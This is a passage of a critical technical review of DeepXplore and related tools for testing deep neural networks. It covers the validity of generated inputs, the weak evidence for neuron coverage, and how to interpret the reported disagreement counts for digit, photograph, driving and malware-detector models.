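Invalid tests can make a test set look more thorough than it is. Dola and colleagues took the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid tests that DeepXplore generated for LeNet-1. The valid tests covered 36 of the network's 52 neurons, a neuron coverage of 0.692. Adding the invalid tests, which the validator had rejected, raised coverage to 42 neurons, or 0.808.

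In a conventional program, an invalid input mostly runs the code that checks inputs and reports errors, so a tester can tell this coverage apart from the rest. But a neural network processes valid and invalid inputs with the same neurons. Across all the networks, tools and coverage measures in the study, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of the comparisons. Rewarding coverage therefore does not steer a search away from invalid inputs and may even steer it towards them.

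### Adding validity to the objective

The remedy that Dola and colleagues propose is to make the validity score part of what the search maximizes:

$$\text{obj}_{\text{valid}}(x) = \text{obj}(x) + \lambda\, p(x \mid \hat{\mu}, \hat{\sigma})$$

The first term is the objective of the original tool. The second is the probability that the autoencoder assigns to the current input, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Because the autoencoder is a neural network, this probability has a gradient with respect to the pixels. Following that gradient moves the input back towards the training data, while the first term increases the disagreement between the models. The search saves an input only if it reveals an error and its probability is above the threshold.

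Dola and colleagues compared this search with ordinary DeepXplore on 200 seeds from each dataset, allowing up to 30 steps per seed. For a fair comparison, they added a filter to DeepXplore that discarded invalid tests and let the search continue. The new objective produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for the digit classifiers and 1.6 times as many for the house-number classifiers. For LeNet-1, the number rose from 1 to 29. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. Both times are far longer than the one second Pei and colleagues reported per test, valid or not, though the hardware and search limits differed.

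However, the same autoencoder guided the search and judged its results. A search that maximizes a score can find inputs on which the score is wrong, just as a search for adversarial examples finds inputs that a classifier mislabels. The experiment shows that the new term helps generated images pass the validator, but not that people would find those images easier to recognize.

Dola and colleagues also suggest placing such a validator in front of the deployed network, so that the system returns an error for any input unlike the training data. The network would then need testing only on inputs that pass the validator. Without the validator, a camera with a blocked lens still sends its picture to the network, so a tester may have good reason to check how the network handles such pictures.

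### What people accept as valid

Riccio and Tonella consider an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels, even if the input looks unrealistic. For example, a strangely coloured picture of a dog is valid for an animal classifier if people can still tell that it shows a dog.

Riccio and Tonella compared five input generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal codes of an image generator, and DeepJanus redraws a digit as a line drawing and changes its control points. Each tool produced 100 digits, 100 house numbers and 20 photographs, except DeepJanus, which could not handle photographs. Every seed image showed a "5" or a pizza. Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore to look for a wrong answer from one network instead of a disagreement between several, so their results for it reflect its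 rules for altering images more than its original search.

The researchers recruited 220 people online, and two of them judged each image. Each person either named the class they saw or answered that the image showed none, and the researchers discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the share of images that people judged valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept the seed's label.

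| Generator | Digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

People accepted most of the images, but how often the judges agreed with each other varies. The two judges agreed on only 68% of DeepXplore's house numbers. DLFuzz's noise is faint, so the lost labels among its house numbers may be partly due to how hard such small pictures are to read even when unaltered.

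Riccio and Tonella also gave the images to two automated validators. One was Dola and colleagues' autoencoder, and the other was SelfOracle, a similar tool that sets its threshold from valid images alone. These validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people on 78%. Agreement with people was much worse for DeepXplore's digits. People agreed with each other on 93 of these digits, accepting 75 and rejecting 18. Dola and colleagues' validator rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted and accepted all 18 that people rejected.

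Riccio and Tonella attribute many of the wrong rejections to the background. Every digit in the training data is on a completely black background, so a grey one makes an image unfamiliar to the autoencoder even when anyone could read the digit. This casts doubt on the high shares of invalid tests that Dola and colleagues found for the lighting rule. The search should also find situations that the training data lack, such as a white trailer against a bright sky, but a validator that rejects whatever differs from the training data may reject those too.

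For photographs, the validators had the opposite fault: they accepted every image, including some that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts. The ImageNet training data are so varied that an autoencoder learns to rebuild almost anything. The autoencoder's 87% agreement with people on photographs is therefore no evidence that it can recognize invalid images.

### Valid images that have changed class

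One of Sinvad's house-number images began as a "5" and ended as a clear "1". It is valid because people can read it, but it no longer matches the seed's label. A tool that tests a single network against that label would count the answer "1" as a mistake, although it is correct. Such a test can be very misleading on Sinvad's house numbers, since people judged 90% of the images valid but only 9% of those still showed a "5".

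Comparing models avoids this mistake because it doesn't require an input to keep its seed's label. If one network classifies Sinvad's image as "5" and another classifies it as "1", the first is wrong, but a tester who relied on the seed's label would blame the second. An image halfway between "5" and "1" is harder to deal with because it may have no single correct label that could be determined by a vote.

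Automated validators do not detect a change of class, because they measure how closely an image resembles the training data as a whole. A clear "1" resembles that data as closely as a clear "5".

### Validity in more recent studies

Studies of newer generators have continued to ask people, though not always the same question. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested a way to make an image generator more cautious. They moved each latent code $w$ towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

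$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves the code unchanged, and smaller values give more typical but less varied images. Two people judged 25 generated MNIST images for each setting and accepted 44% at $\psi = 1$, 80% at 0.6 and 68% at 0.5. The difference between 80% and 68% is only three images. For CIFAR-10, the share accepted rose from 52% at $\psi = 1$ to 68% at 0.6.

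The judges said whether each image was a valid example of its source class. A "no" could mean that the image showed no digit or a different digit, so these percentages are not comparable with the high shares of valid digits that Riccio and Tonella found. *XMutant* (2025), a study of a tool that tests several kinds of network, separates the two cases. An image is valid if people see any digit, and it has kept its label if they see the intended one.

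*DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that alters photographs with a language model and an image generator. People judged that 299 of 300 altered ImageNet pictures still showed the original object. In driving scenes, pedestrians remained in 11 of the 13 images that people agreed on (84.6%). Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, collected 364 human evaluations and found that the best generator depends on the task. An autoencoder was good enough for handwritten digits, but more complex pictures needed a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise.

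Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked on a better automated validator. Their industrial partner tests networks that look for faults in power grids, and it adds artificial snow to Korean photographs to imitate Canadian winters. Some of the altered pictures are usable, but some are so white that even an expert could not see a fault, and others have snowflakes where they make no sense. The validator compares each altered picture with its original on 13 measures, including edge sharpness, texture and an autoencoder's error. A small classifier combines these measures. Whenever it is unsure, a person labels some of the remaining pictures and the classifier learns from those labels.

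This validator was right for 97% of the images on average. Even without the extra questions to people, using all 13 measures improved accuracy by 15.0% over using the autoencoder's error alone. However, people first had to label 25% to 75% of the images by hand to train the validators in this comparison.

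## What the neuron-coverage term adds

The coverage term slows the search for disagreements, so it needs a separate justification. Pei and colleagues argue that a search for disagreements alone may keep finding the same fault. Once two models disagree on a darkened image, tiny changes to that image can produce many more disagreements with the same cause. Rewarding inputs that activate new neurons should push the search towards other faults.

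The argument's premise is that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input, so the activated neurons show which learned rules the tests have exercised. Pei and colleagues imagine a toy network that distinguishes cars from faces, in which one neuron responds to red and another to noses. A picture of a clown with a red nose would activate both, and the network might classify it as a car. Ordinary test images rarely show a red nose, so testing with them would miss this mistake.

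However, neuron coverage would not necessarily lead a tester to the clown. A red car activates the "red" neuron and an ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron. After those two pictures, both neurons count as covered, so activating them together with the clown does not raise coverage. The fault depends on a combination of neurons, but neuron coverage counts each neuron separately. A network of eight neurons has 256 combinations of active and inactive neurons, yet full coverage only requires each neuron to be active once.

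### DeepXplore's own experiments

Pei and colleagues first compared neuron coverage with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Ten random inputs executed every line of code for all fifteen networks but activated at most 33.1% of any network's neurons at a threshold of 0.75. Code coverage is useless here because every input runs through the same code, but the comparison does not show that neuron coverage is a good measure of testing.

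Another experiment compared pairs of digit images in LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 of them. On average, two images of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common, and two images of different digits had 45.9. Coverage therefore rises with variety among the inputs, at least when they show different digits. But an ordinary test set already contains all ten digits, and the experiment did not examine errors.

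In the most direct test of the coverage term, Pei and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 random MNIST seeds with $\lambda_2$ at 0, which removes the term, and again with $\lambda_2$ at 1. They ran this comparison three times, measuring coverage at a threshold of 0.25. The next table gives each result without the term and then with it.

| Run | Neuron coverage | Average L1 distance | Disagreements found |
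|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4%, 70.6% | 237.9, 283.3 | 871, 776 |
| 2 | 66.7%, 67.8% | 194.6, 253.2 | 789, 680 |
| 3 | 68.9%, 70.2% | 170.8, 182.7 | 734, 658 |

Coverage rose by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this a good trade because the average L1 distance, which they call diversity, went up in every run.

But L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, measures how much the search changed each image, not how much the faults differ from each other. A hundred images that all expose the same fault still score highly if the search changed each one a lot.

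The lighting rule, the only image rule in these runs, makes this problem worse. Except for pixels that reach the limit, the L1 distance is the brightness shift multiplied by 784. The increase in the first run therefore means the average brightness shift was about 19% larger, perhaps only because the search needed more steps to reach a disagreement. The runs also differ a lot. The distance with the term in the third run is smaller than the distance without it in either of the first two.

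Pei and colleagues are right that a raw count of disagreements is also a poor measure, since many may share a cause. To show that the neuron-coverage term helps, they would have had to sort the disagreements by cause and count the causes, which they did not do.

A further experiment compared the neuron coverage of equal numbers of inputs generated by DeepXplore, produced by an adversarial attack and chosen at random from the test set. DeepXplore's inputs covered on average 34.4% more neurons than the random ones and 33.2% more than the adversarial ones. These figures depend on the threshold, and coverage fell for all three sets of inputs as Pei and colleagues raised it.

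These gains come from comparing the whole tool with other sources of images, whereas the MNIST runs isolate the term and show far smaller gains of 1.1 to 1.3 points. Much of the extra coverage may come simply from altering the images, with or without the term. The number of inputs also matters, because more inputs leave fewer neurons for the term to activate, and this comparison used only as many inputs as 1% of the test set.

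### Coverage and the number of faults

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on single networks. They wrote a term that rewards more varied neuron activations and added it to two well-known adversarial attacks, much as DeepXplore adds its coverage term to the search for disagreements. They checked how many defects the resulting tests revealed, how natural the images looked and how evenly the networks' predictions were spread across the classes.

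In most of their set-ups, higher coverage came with fewer defects, less natural images and answers concentrated on fewer classes. The lower defect count agrees with DeepXplore's MNIST runs, and the less natural images fit Dola and colleagues' finding that invalid tests raise coverage. The result for classes matters most here. The coverage term narrowed the spread of answers, which still doesn't count causes but measures variety better than distance from the seed does.

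*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) points out a simpler flaw in much of the earlier evidence for coverage. Researchers had added adversarial images to a test set and attributed the rise in coverage to the images being adversarial, but adding any images can raise coverage. In one check, 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images reached 58.53% on a finer version of neuron coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

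Chen and colleagues therefore kept the size of the test sets fixed. For nine pairs of datasets and networks, they built test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, each a random mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs, with 500 sets for every combination of network, size and attack. If coverage indicates how well a test set reveals errors, sets with a larger share of adversarial inputs should have higher coverage. They measured the relationship between share and coverage with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. They call a correlation of at least 0.4 moderate.

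The next table shows how often each of seven criteria reached 0.4 with test sets of 1,000 inputs. The last criterion does not apply to networks that output a steering angle, so it has fewer cases.

| Criterion | What it counts | Cases at 0.4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons with an output above a threshold | 0 of 29 |
| Top-k | Neurons that were among the three most active in their layer | 2 of 29 |
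| K-multisection | Parts of each neuron's usual range of outputs | 1 of 29 |
| Boundary | Outputs above or below that range | 3 of 29 |
| Strong activation | Outputs above that range | 5 of 29 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | Levels of how improbable a layer's outputs are, given the training data | 13 of 29 |
| Distance-based surprise | Levels of how far a layer's outputs are from those for training data | 5 of 25 |

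For plain neuron coverage, the highest correlation was 0.34 and the lowest was −0.86. The lowest came from a driving network of a design that Pei and colleagues had also tested, on images with randomly altered lighting. Test sets with more of these images tended to have lower coverage. For test sets made only of ordinary images, no criterion had a correlation as high as 0.4 with the share of images that revealed errors, on any network.

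This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage to predict how many errors a test set will reveal. It is weaker evidence against the claim about variety, because a test set full of adversarial images that exploit a single weakness would count as highly effective in this study.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether coverage is related to the quality of the network itself. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods and retrained it separately on the adversarial images from each attack, for a total of 100 networks. One of their measures of robustness, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an image that can alter the network's answer.

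Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29. This result has little bearing on the choice of tests, because Dong and colleagues measured coverage with the same test images for every network, and a network whose neurons activate easily will have high coverage on any test set. In a more relevant comparison, they checked whether networks became more robust when the added adversarial images raised coverage more, and found no correlation for neuron coverage. They suggest that retraining may be part of the reason, since it can produce a rather different network, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug usually leaves the rest of the program alone.

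### A replication with a different comparison

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeats and extends a 2020 experiment by Shenao Yan and colleagues. The experiment compares coverage-driven tools, which alter images and favour alterations that raise coverage, with gradient-based attacks, which follow a network's gradient towards a wrong answer. The replication confirms the original conclusion that the coverage-driven tools are less effective at uncovering defects and at making networks more robust.

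These results support Harel-Canada and colleagues' conclusion that raising coverage is a poor way to find defects, but they do not replicate the experiment behind it. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a coverage term to an attack, so they could compare tests from the same attack with more or less coverage. The 2022 replication compares different kinds of tool, which also differ in how they alter images. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that when high-coverage testing finds faults, the cause is more likely the search for adversarial inputs than the coverage, an explanation that fits both experiments.

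One result in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* is more favourable to coverage-driven tools. Retraining on images from gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects these tools had found, even when the tools could make only differentiable changes. The tools may therefore find faults that the attacks miss, which is close to what Pei and colleagues hoped for. It is still unclear whether this is due to coverage or to some other difference in how the tools search.

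### Better things to count

Some researchers have responded by changing what coverage counts. K-multisection coverage records the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data and divides it into $k$ sections, 1,000 in Chen and colleagues' study. An image puts each neuron's output in at most one section, so in a network of $N$ neurons it can cover at most $N$ of the $kN$ sections, or 0.1% with 1,000 sections. This makes full coverage much harder to reach. Top-k coverage needs no threshold, because it depends only on how a neuron ranks within its layer. A related criterion counts the patterns that the most active neurons form across layers, which could distinguish the clown from the car and the face. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes counting paths of neurons through the network to reflect its decision logic.

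Surprise coverage compares a chosen layer's outputs on test inputs with its outputs on the training data, rather than treating neurons individually. It gives each test input a surprise score, divides the range of scores between a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ into sections, and counts the sections that the test set reaches. The likelihood-based version did best in Chen and colleagues' comparison, with correlations of about 0.91 for LeNet-5.

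That success depends heavily on $U$, which is supposed to exclude inputs irrelevant to the task. Chen and colleagues first set it to the highest score of any test input. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of test inputs, the correlations for LeNet-5 fell to between −0.23 and 0.08, and those for a CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.54–0.71 to about −0.85. They found no guidance on how to choose the bound. Automated validators present a similar difficulty, because a high score may belong to a rare but valid scene or to a ruined image.

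Researchers still use coverage despite the dispute. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and lists as an open problem how structural coverage, the kind that counts neurons, relates to the goals of testing. It describes the link between higher coverage and more errors as an assumption of the field.

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven criteria in a tool that repeatedly alters images with effects such as fog, blur and changes in brightness. It tested each criterion on four datasets with three ways of choosing seeds, for 84 set-ups. Retraining on the generated images raised accuracy on other altered images by 77.5 percentage points on average, but the choice of criterion made only a modest difference.

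The running times differed far more. A criterion based mainly on the centre of each class in the network's internal outputs took about 128 minutes on average, neuron coverage nearly nine times as long, and k-multisection coverage more than two days. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that testers should prefer the faster criteria. All 84 set-ups used a coverage criterion, so the comparison does not show what a search without one would have achieved. The similar gains from such different criteria suggest that the altered images themselves may account for most of the benefit.

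### Searching for disagreements without the term

A cross-model search can find disagreements without the coverage term. The gradient search works the same way with $\lambda_2$ set to 0, and it found more disagreements with that setting in all three MNIST runs. The tester loses coverage as a stopping rule, but can limit the time or the number of seeds instead. Coverage is a doubtful guide to when to stop because the digit search reached full coverage, outside the fully connected layers, with only nine seeds, while the runs on 2,000 seeds found hundreds of disagreements.

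The risk of finding one fault many times is also smaller than the argument for the term implies. DeepXplore moves to the next seed as soon as it has saved a disagreement, so it doesn't fill the test set with small variations on one image. It also picks at random which model to push away from the others. Different seeds can still expose the same fault, for instance if one model misreads every dark "5", so the choice of seeds matters. Vekariya and colleagues found that the tool TensorFuzz drew its errors from only 7% of the available seeds, and that a rule that spreads effort more evenly across seeds raised the share to 78%.

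A fair test would collect equal numbers of disagreements from searches with and without the term, then count the distinct causes in each set. A rough version could count the distinct pairs of conflicting answers instead, such as "3" and "8". Among these studies, only Pei and colleagues searched for disagreements between models both with and without the term, in their MNIST runs. They found fewer disagreements with it, but didn't measure the variety of faults. Until someone measures that, a tester has good reason to leave the term out and use the time to try more varied seeds.

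## Error counts for image, driving and malware models

Pei and colleagues tested DeepXplore on fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets. They base their claim that the tool finds thousands of errors on the number of disagreements it found in these tests. Each run started from 2,000 seeds chosen at random from a dataset's test set.

### The networks and their data

Pei and colleagues trained three small digit classifiers designed in the 1990s, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, on the 60,000 MNIST training images. For photographs they used VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50, which other researchers had already trained on part of ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million labelled pictures.

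The driving data come from a competition run by Udacity, an online school. A camera behind a car's windscreen filmed the road while a person drove, and each frame is labelled with the steering angle at that moment. The dataset has 101,396 training frames and 5,614 test frames.

Pei and colleagues knew of no public neural network for detecting malicious PDF files, so they built three, with two, three and four hidden layers of 200 neurons each. The networks take 135 features of a file as input, such as its number of fonts. The training set had 5,000 harmless and 12,205 malicious files, and the test set had 5,000 of each. For Android apps, they used the Drebin dataset, which covers 129,013 apps. They copied three network designs from earlier work and trained them on a random 66% of the apps.

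| Data | Network | Neurons | Reported accuracy | Disagreements from 2,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1 | 52 | 98.33% | 1,073 |
| | LeNet-4 | 148 | 98.59% | 1,968 |
| | LeNet-5 | 268 | 98.96% | 827 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | VGG-16 | 14,888 | 92.6% | 1,969 |
| | VGG-19 | 16,168 | 92.7% | 1,976 |
| | ResNet50 | 94,059 | 96.43% | 1,996 |
| Driving (Udacity) | DAVE-orig | 1,560 | 99.91% | 1,720 |
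| | DAVE-norminit | 1,560 | 99.94% | 1,866 |
| | DAVE-dropout | 844 | 99.96% | 1,930 |
| PDF malware | 2 hidden layers | 402 | 96.15% | 1,103 |
| | 3 hidden layers | 602 | 96.25% | 789 |
| | 4 hidden layers | 802 | 96.47% | 1,253 |
| Android malware | Layers of 200 and 200 | 402 | 98.6% | 2,000 |
| | Layers of 50 and 50 | 102 | 96.82% | 2,000 |
| | Layers of 200 and 10 | 212 | 92.66% | 2,000 |

The accuracy column uses three measures. For photographs, it is the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five most probable classes, although the search compares only the top one. For driving, it is one minus the mean squared error. For the rest, it is the share of correct answers.

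Because the search saves only one disagreement per seed, a single pass through the seeds can find at most 2,000. The three counts for each dataset add up to more than that, so they must come from separate runs. Each run presumably changed inputs to make the network named in the row disagree with the other two.

### What the counts measure

The last column shows the number of altered inputs on which the compared networks give different answers. Pei and colleagues call each one an erroneous behaviour, but they did not have people check the inputs. The fifteen counts total 24,470, or 82% of a possible 30,000.

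A few of these disagreements may have existed before the search changed any inputs. When digit classifiers disagree about an ordinary image, at least one of them is wrong. The error rates of the three LeNets add up to 4.1%, so they would disagree on at most about 82 of 2,000 typical test digits before the search. The search must therefore have produced nearly all of the differences among the digit classifiers.

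For photographs, driving and PDF files, the most accurate network has the highest count, so a high count does not mean that a network is bad. The count measures how easily the search can separate a network's answer from those of the other two, so it depends on which networks it is compared with. ResNet50, for example, was compared with two VGG networks. If the VGG networks tend to change their answers together, ResNet50 will be the easiest of the three to separate.

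All the image and driving counts come from brightness changes alone, which makes high counts easier to reach than they seem. If the search brightens an image until every pixel reaches the limit, the result is plain white, whatever the seed showed. If one network's answer for plain white differs from that of the other two, every seed brightened that far yields a disagreement. The same can happen with plain black. The published counts do not separate these cases from images that people could still recognize.

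To count the seeds on which a brightness change can make the networks disagree, a tester can run the networks on every brighter and darker version of each seed, without using a gradient. Each seed has at most 510 such versions. This would give the exact count, whereas the gradient search gives only a lower bound. It would also show the smallest change that makes the networks disagree, which is a better measure of their weakness than whether any change does so.

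The validator that Dola and colleagues used allows a rough estimate of how many altered digits are usable. If its rejection rates for brightness changes held for the original runs, about 64 of LeNet-1's 1,073 disagreements and 306 of LeNet-5's 827 would involve valid images. These are probably underestimates, because the validator often rejected digits that people could read.

Pei and colleagues chose the search settings by trial to get many disagreements and high neuron coverage, so the counts come from settings that favor the tool. They consider the number of disagreements a poor measure of test quality for image tasks.

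### Malware detectors

The malware counts have a firmer basis in one respect, because the rules for altering files are meant to keep a malicious program malicious. In one of the two published PDF examples, the search raised the recorded size from 1 to 34, the number of actions from 0 to 21 and the number of end-of-object markers from 1 to 20, and a detector then classified the malicious file as harmless. However, the search changes a list of the file's features, so someone would still have to build a working file with those features to show that the attack succeeds.

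For every seed, the search found an input on which the Android detectors disagreed. In both published examples, a detector misses malware, but most of the 6,000 disagreements probably started from harmless apps. Pei and colleagues say their test sets have similar numbers of samples per class, but a random third of the Android data cannot, since only 5,560 of the 129,013 apps (4.3%) are malicious. About 86 of 2,000 random seeds would be malware. The other disagreements would mostly be false alarms, in which a detector flags a harmless app after the search adds entries to the app's manifest.

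The same imbalance affects the accuracy figures. A detector that labeled every app harmless would be 95.7% accurate on such a test set, compared with 92.66% for the weakest network in the table.

### The driving networks

All three driving networks are versions of DAVE-2, an Nvidia design that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. DAVE-orig copies the published design. DAVE-norminit leaves out the first batch normalization layer, which rescales the numbers passing through the network, and starts training from differently scaled random weights. DAVE-dropout has fewer layers and uses dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Pei and colleagues trained all three on the same Udacity frames.

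The driving models' accuracies of 99.91% to 99.96% are one minus the mean squared error of the steering angle, not the share of correct steering decisions. *DeepTest* (2017), a paper on another tool for testing driving networks, gives the dataset's maximum steering angle as 25 degrees to either side and divides all angles by 25, so a value of 1 means 25 degrees. On that scale, 99.91% corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.0009 and a typical error of 0.03, or 0.75 degrees. If the same errors are measured in degrees, the mean squared error is 0.56 and the "accuracy" drops to 44%.

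A network can also score well on this measure without responding to the road. If a driver's steering angles were typically about 2.5 degrees, or 0.1 on the dataset's scale, a network that always steered straight would have a mean squared error of 0.01 and score 99%.

The size of the error is uncertain. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) gives a mean squared error of 0.09 for the DAVE-2 model that Pei and colleagues released, a hundred times the error implied by the 99.91% figure. A lost percent sign could explain this, since 0.09% is 0.0009. If 0.09 is right, the typical error is 7.5 degrees, and networks that inaccurate could differ by several degrees on ordinary frames, without any search for inputs that make them disagree.

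The papers on DeepXplore do not state how far apart two steering angles must be to count as a disagreement, so the 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements could be mostly sharp turns in opposite directions or mostly small differences. The 2,000 seeds are also less varied than separate photographs would be, because they make up 36% of a test set taken from video, where neighbouring frames look much alike. One dark bend may therefore account for many disagreements.

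The guardrail example shows a clear error, because darkening the image did not move the road and left was still the correct direction. The network only produced a steering angle for a still image. When Pei and colleagues write that the car "crashes into the guardrail", they are describing what they expect would follow from that angle.

### From one wrong angle to a crash

Whether a crash would follow depends on how long the error lasts. Take a car travelling straight at speed $v$ with a distance $L$ between its axles. If its front wheels stay turned by a wrong angle $\delta$ for $t$ seconds, it drifts sideways by about

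$$y = \frac{v^2 \tan\delta}{2L}\,t^2$$

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with axles 2.7 metres apart and a steering error of 2 degrees, drifts 1.5 metres in about one second. If the camera takes 20 frames per second, that means 20 wrong angles in a row. One wrong angle would turn the car by only about half a degree, and the car would have to continue uncorrected for ten seconds to drift as far. Later frames would normally lead the network to steer back long before then.

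An error caused by poor light may well last that long, because dusk darkens every frame. But DeepXplore alters each seed separately and does not check whether the network also fails on the following frames.

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes two ways of testing a steering network. Offline testing, which DeepXplore uses, runs the network on recorded images. In online testing, a simulator sends the network an image, moves the car according to the predicted angle and produces the next image from the car's new position. The study counts a safety violation when the car strays 1.5 metres or more from the centre of its lane.

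Small errors can add up in online testing because each one changes what the camera sees next. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently. Offline error correlated much more strongly with driving quality when they chose the test data and error measure carefully. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) also rejects mean squared error as a guide to failures on the road, because a tester cannot trace how individual and sometimes small errors lead to a failure.

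*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) found that offline testing missed many of the safety violations that online testing caught, but that large offline errors always led to severe violations online. This supports taking the guardrail example seriously if the wrong angle was large. It is little help in interpreting the full driving counts, which do not record the size of the differences. According to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), it is still unclear whether current offline evaluation reflects how models perform on the road.

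A real car also has safeguards outside the network. Foretellix, a company that tests automated driving, argues in its blog post *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* that a car needs a "safety wrapper" of ordinary software around the network, so a tester should check whether the wrapper catches each error. Pei and his co-authors agreed in their reply and said the wrapper was a good target for testing too.

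Another objection in the post is that driving often has no single right answer. A car may be able to turn either left or right, and two good networks may differ slightly on when it is safe to start a turn. A disagreement is then only a possible error, and someone has to check the cases by hand. This objection does not apply to the guardrail example, where turning right is plainly wrong, but it does apply to a total count of disagreements that nobody has checked.

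### Finding mislabelled training data

In another experiment, Pei and colleagues knew in advance which network was at fault. They trained one LeNet-5 on the normal MNIST training images and another on a copy with 30% of the nines relabelled as ones. An attacker might corrupt training data this way to make a network fail on certain inputs.

They then used DeepXplore to generate images that the clean network classified as "9" and the corrupted one as "1", and searched the training set for the images most like them, using a standard measure of structural similarity. This procedure identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of nines, so about 1,800 were mislabelled and the procedure found roughly 1,700 of them.

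The result shows that a disagreement can be traced to its cause in the training data, which the main counts do not cover. But Pei and colleagues do not report how many correctly labelled images the procedure flagged by mistake. Without that number, the 95.6% figure is hard to judge, because flagging every image labelled "1" would find all the mislabelled 9s along with about 6,700 real 1s.

Pei and colleagues also directed the search at nines and ones from the start, but a real tester would not know which labels an attacker had changed. A tester with a trustworthy network can find the altered labels more simply by running it on the suspect training set and listing the images labelled "1" that it classifies as "9". The clean LeNet-5 is about 99% accurate, so this should find nearly all of them. Pei and colleagues did not compare their procedure with this one, so the experiment does not show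 that the search was needed.

### Independent re-runs

Other researchers have run DeepXplore on image and steering models, usually to compare it with their own tools. Dola and colleagues used 500 seeds each from MNIST and the house-number photographs, but they studied how many results were valid rather than how often the search succeeded. *DLFuzz* (2018) gives relative figures; on average, its tool produced 338.59% more adversarial inputs than DeepXplore.

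In *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020) provide the closest comparison with the original counts. They ran DeepXplore's code unchanged on the same digit and driving network designs and recorded at most one disagreement per seed. They report success rates, so the next table converts the original counts to percentages of 2,000 seeds. Both columns are for brightness changes.

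| Network | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 53.7% | 69.7% |
| LeNet-4 | 98.4% | 70.3% |
| LeNet-5 | 41.4% | 79.6% |
| DAVE-orig | 86.0% | 21.2% |
| DAVE-norminit | 93.3% | 43.5% |
| DAVE-dropout | 96.5% | 45.1% |

For digits, the averages are fairly close, at 64% in the original and 73% in the re-run, but the results for individual networks differ more. LeNet-4 no longer stands out, and LeNet-5 goes from the lowest rate to the highest. Separately trained copies of one design can have different decision boundaries, which may be enough to explain these changes. The changes are another reason not to read the original counts as a ranking of the three designs.

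In the re-run, the average for the driving networks falls from 92% to 37%, although the three networks keep the same order. Allowing fewer steps per seed or using a stricter rule for when two angles differ could cause such a drop. The re-run confirms that brightness changes can separate these networks, but not that they do so on nearly every frame.

Matos Júnior and colleagues also tried DeepXplore's other two image rules. On driving frames, covering a single rectangle of the image made the networks disagree on 93% of seeds on average, while adding small dark patches did so on only 7%. The choice of rule therefore affects the count far more than the differences between the three networks do, and a count from one rule is weak evidence of how the networks handle other conditions.

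The re-run was also slower, averaging 5.6 seconds for digits and 11.0 seconds for driving frames with the brightness rule, on the same model of graphics processor that Pei and colleagues had used. They had reported finding the first disagreement in well under a second for both, though the two measurements may not cover the same work.

The altered digits in the re-run were an average Euclidean distance of 14.0 from their seeds. Each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so shifting every pixel by 0.5 would give the same distance. A shift of that size would turn a digit's black background mid-grey.

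## Follow-up tools that alter existing inputs

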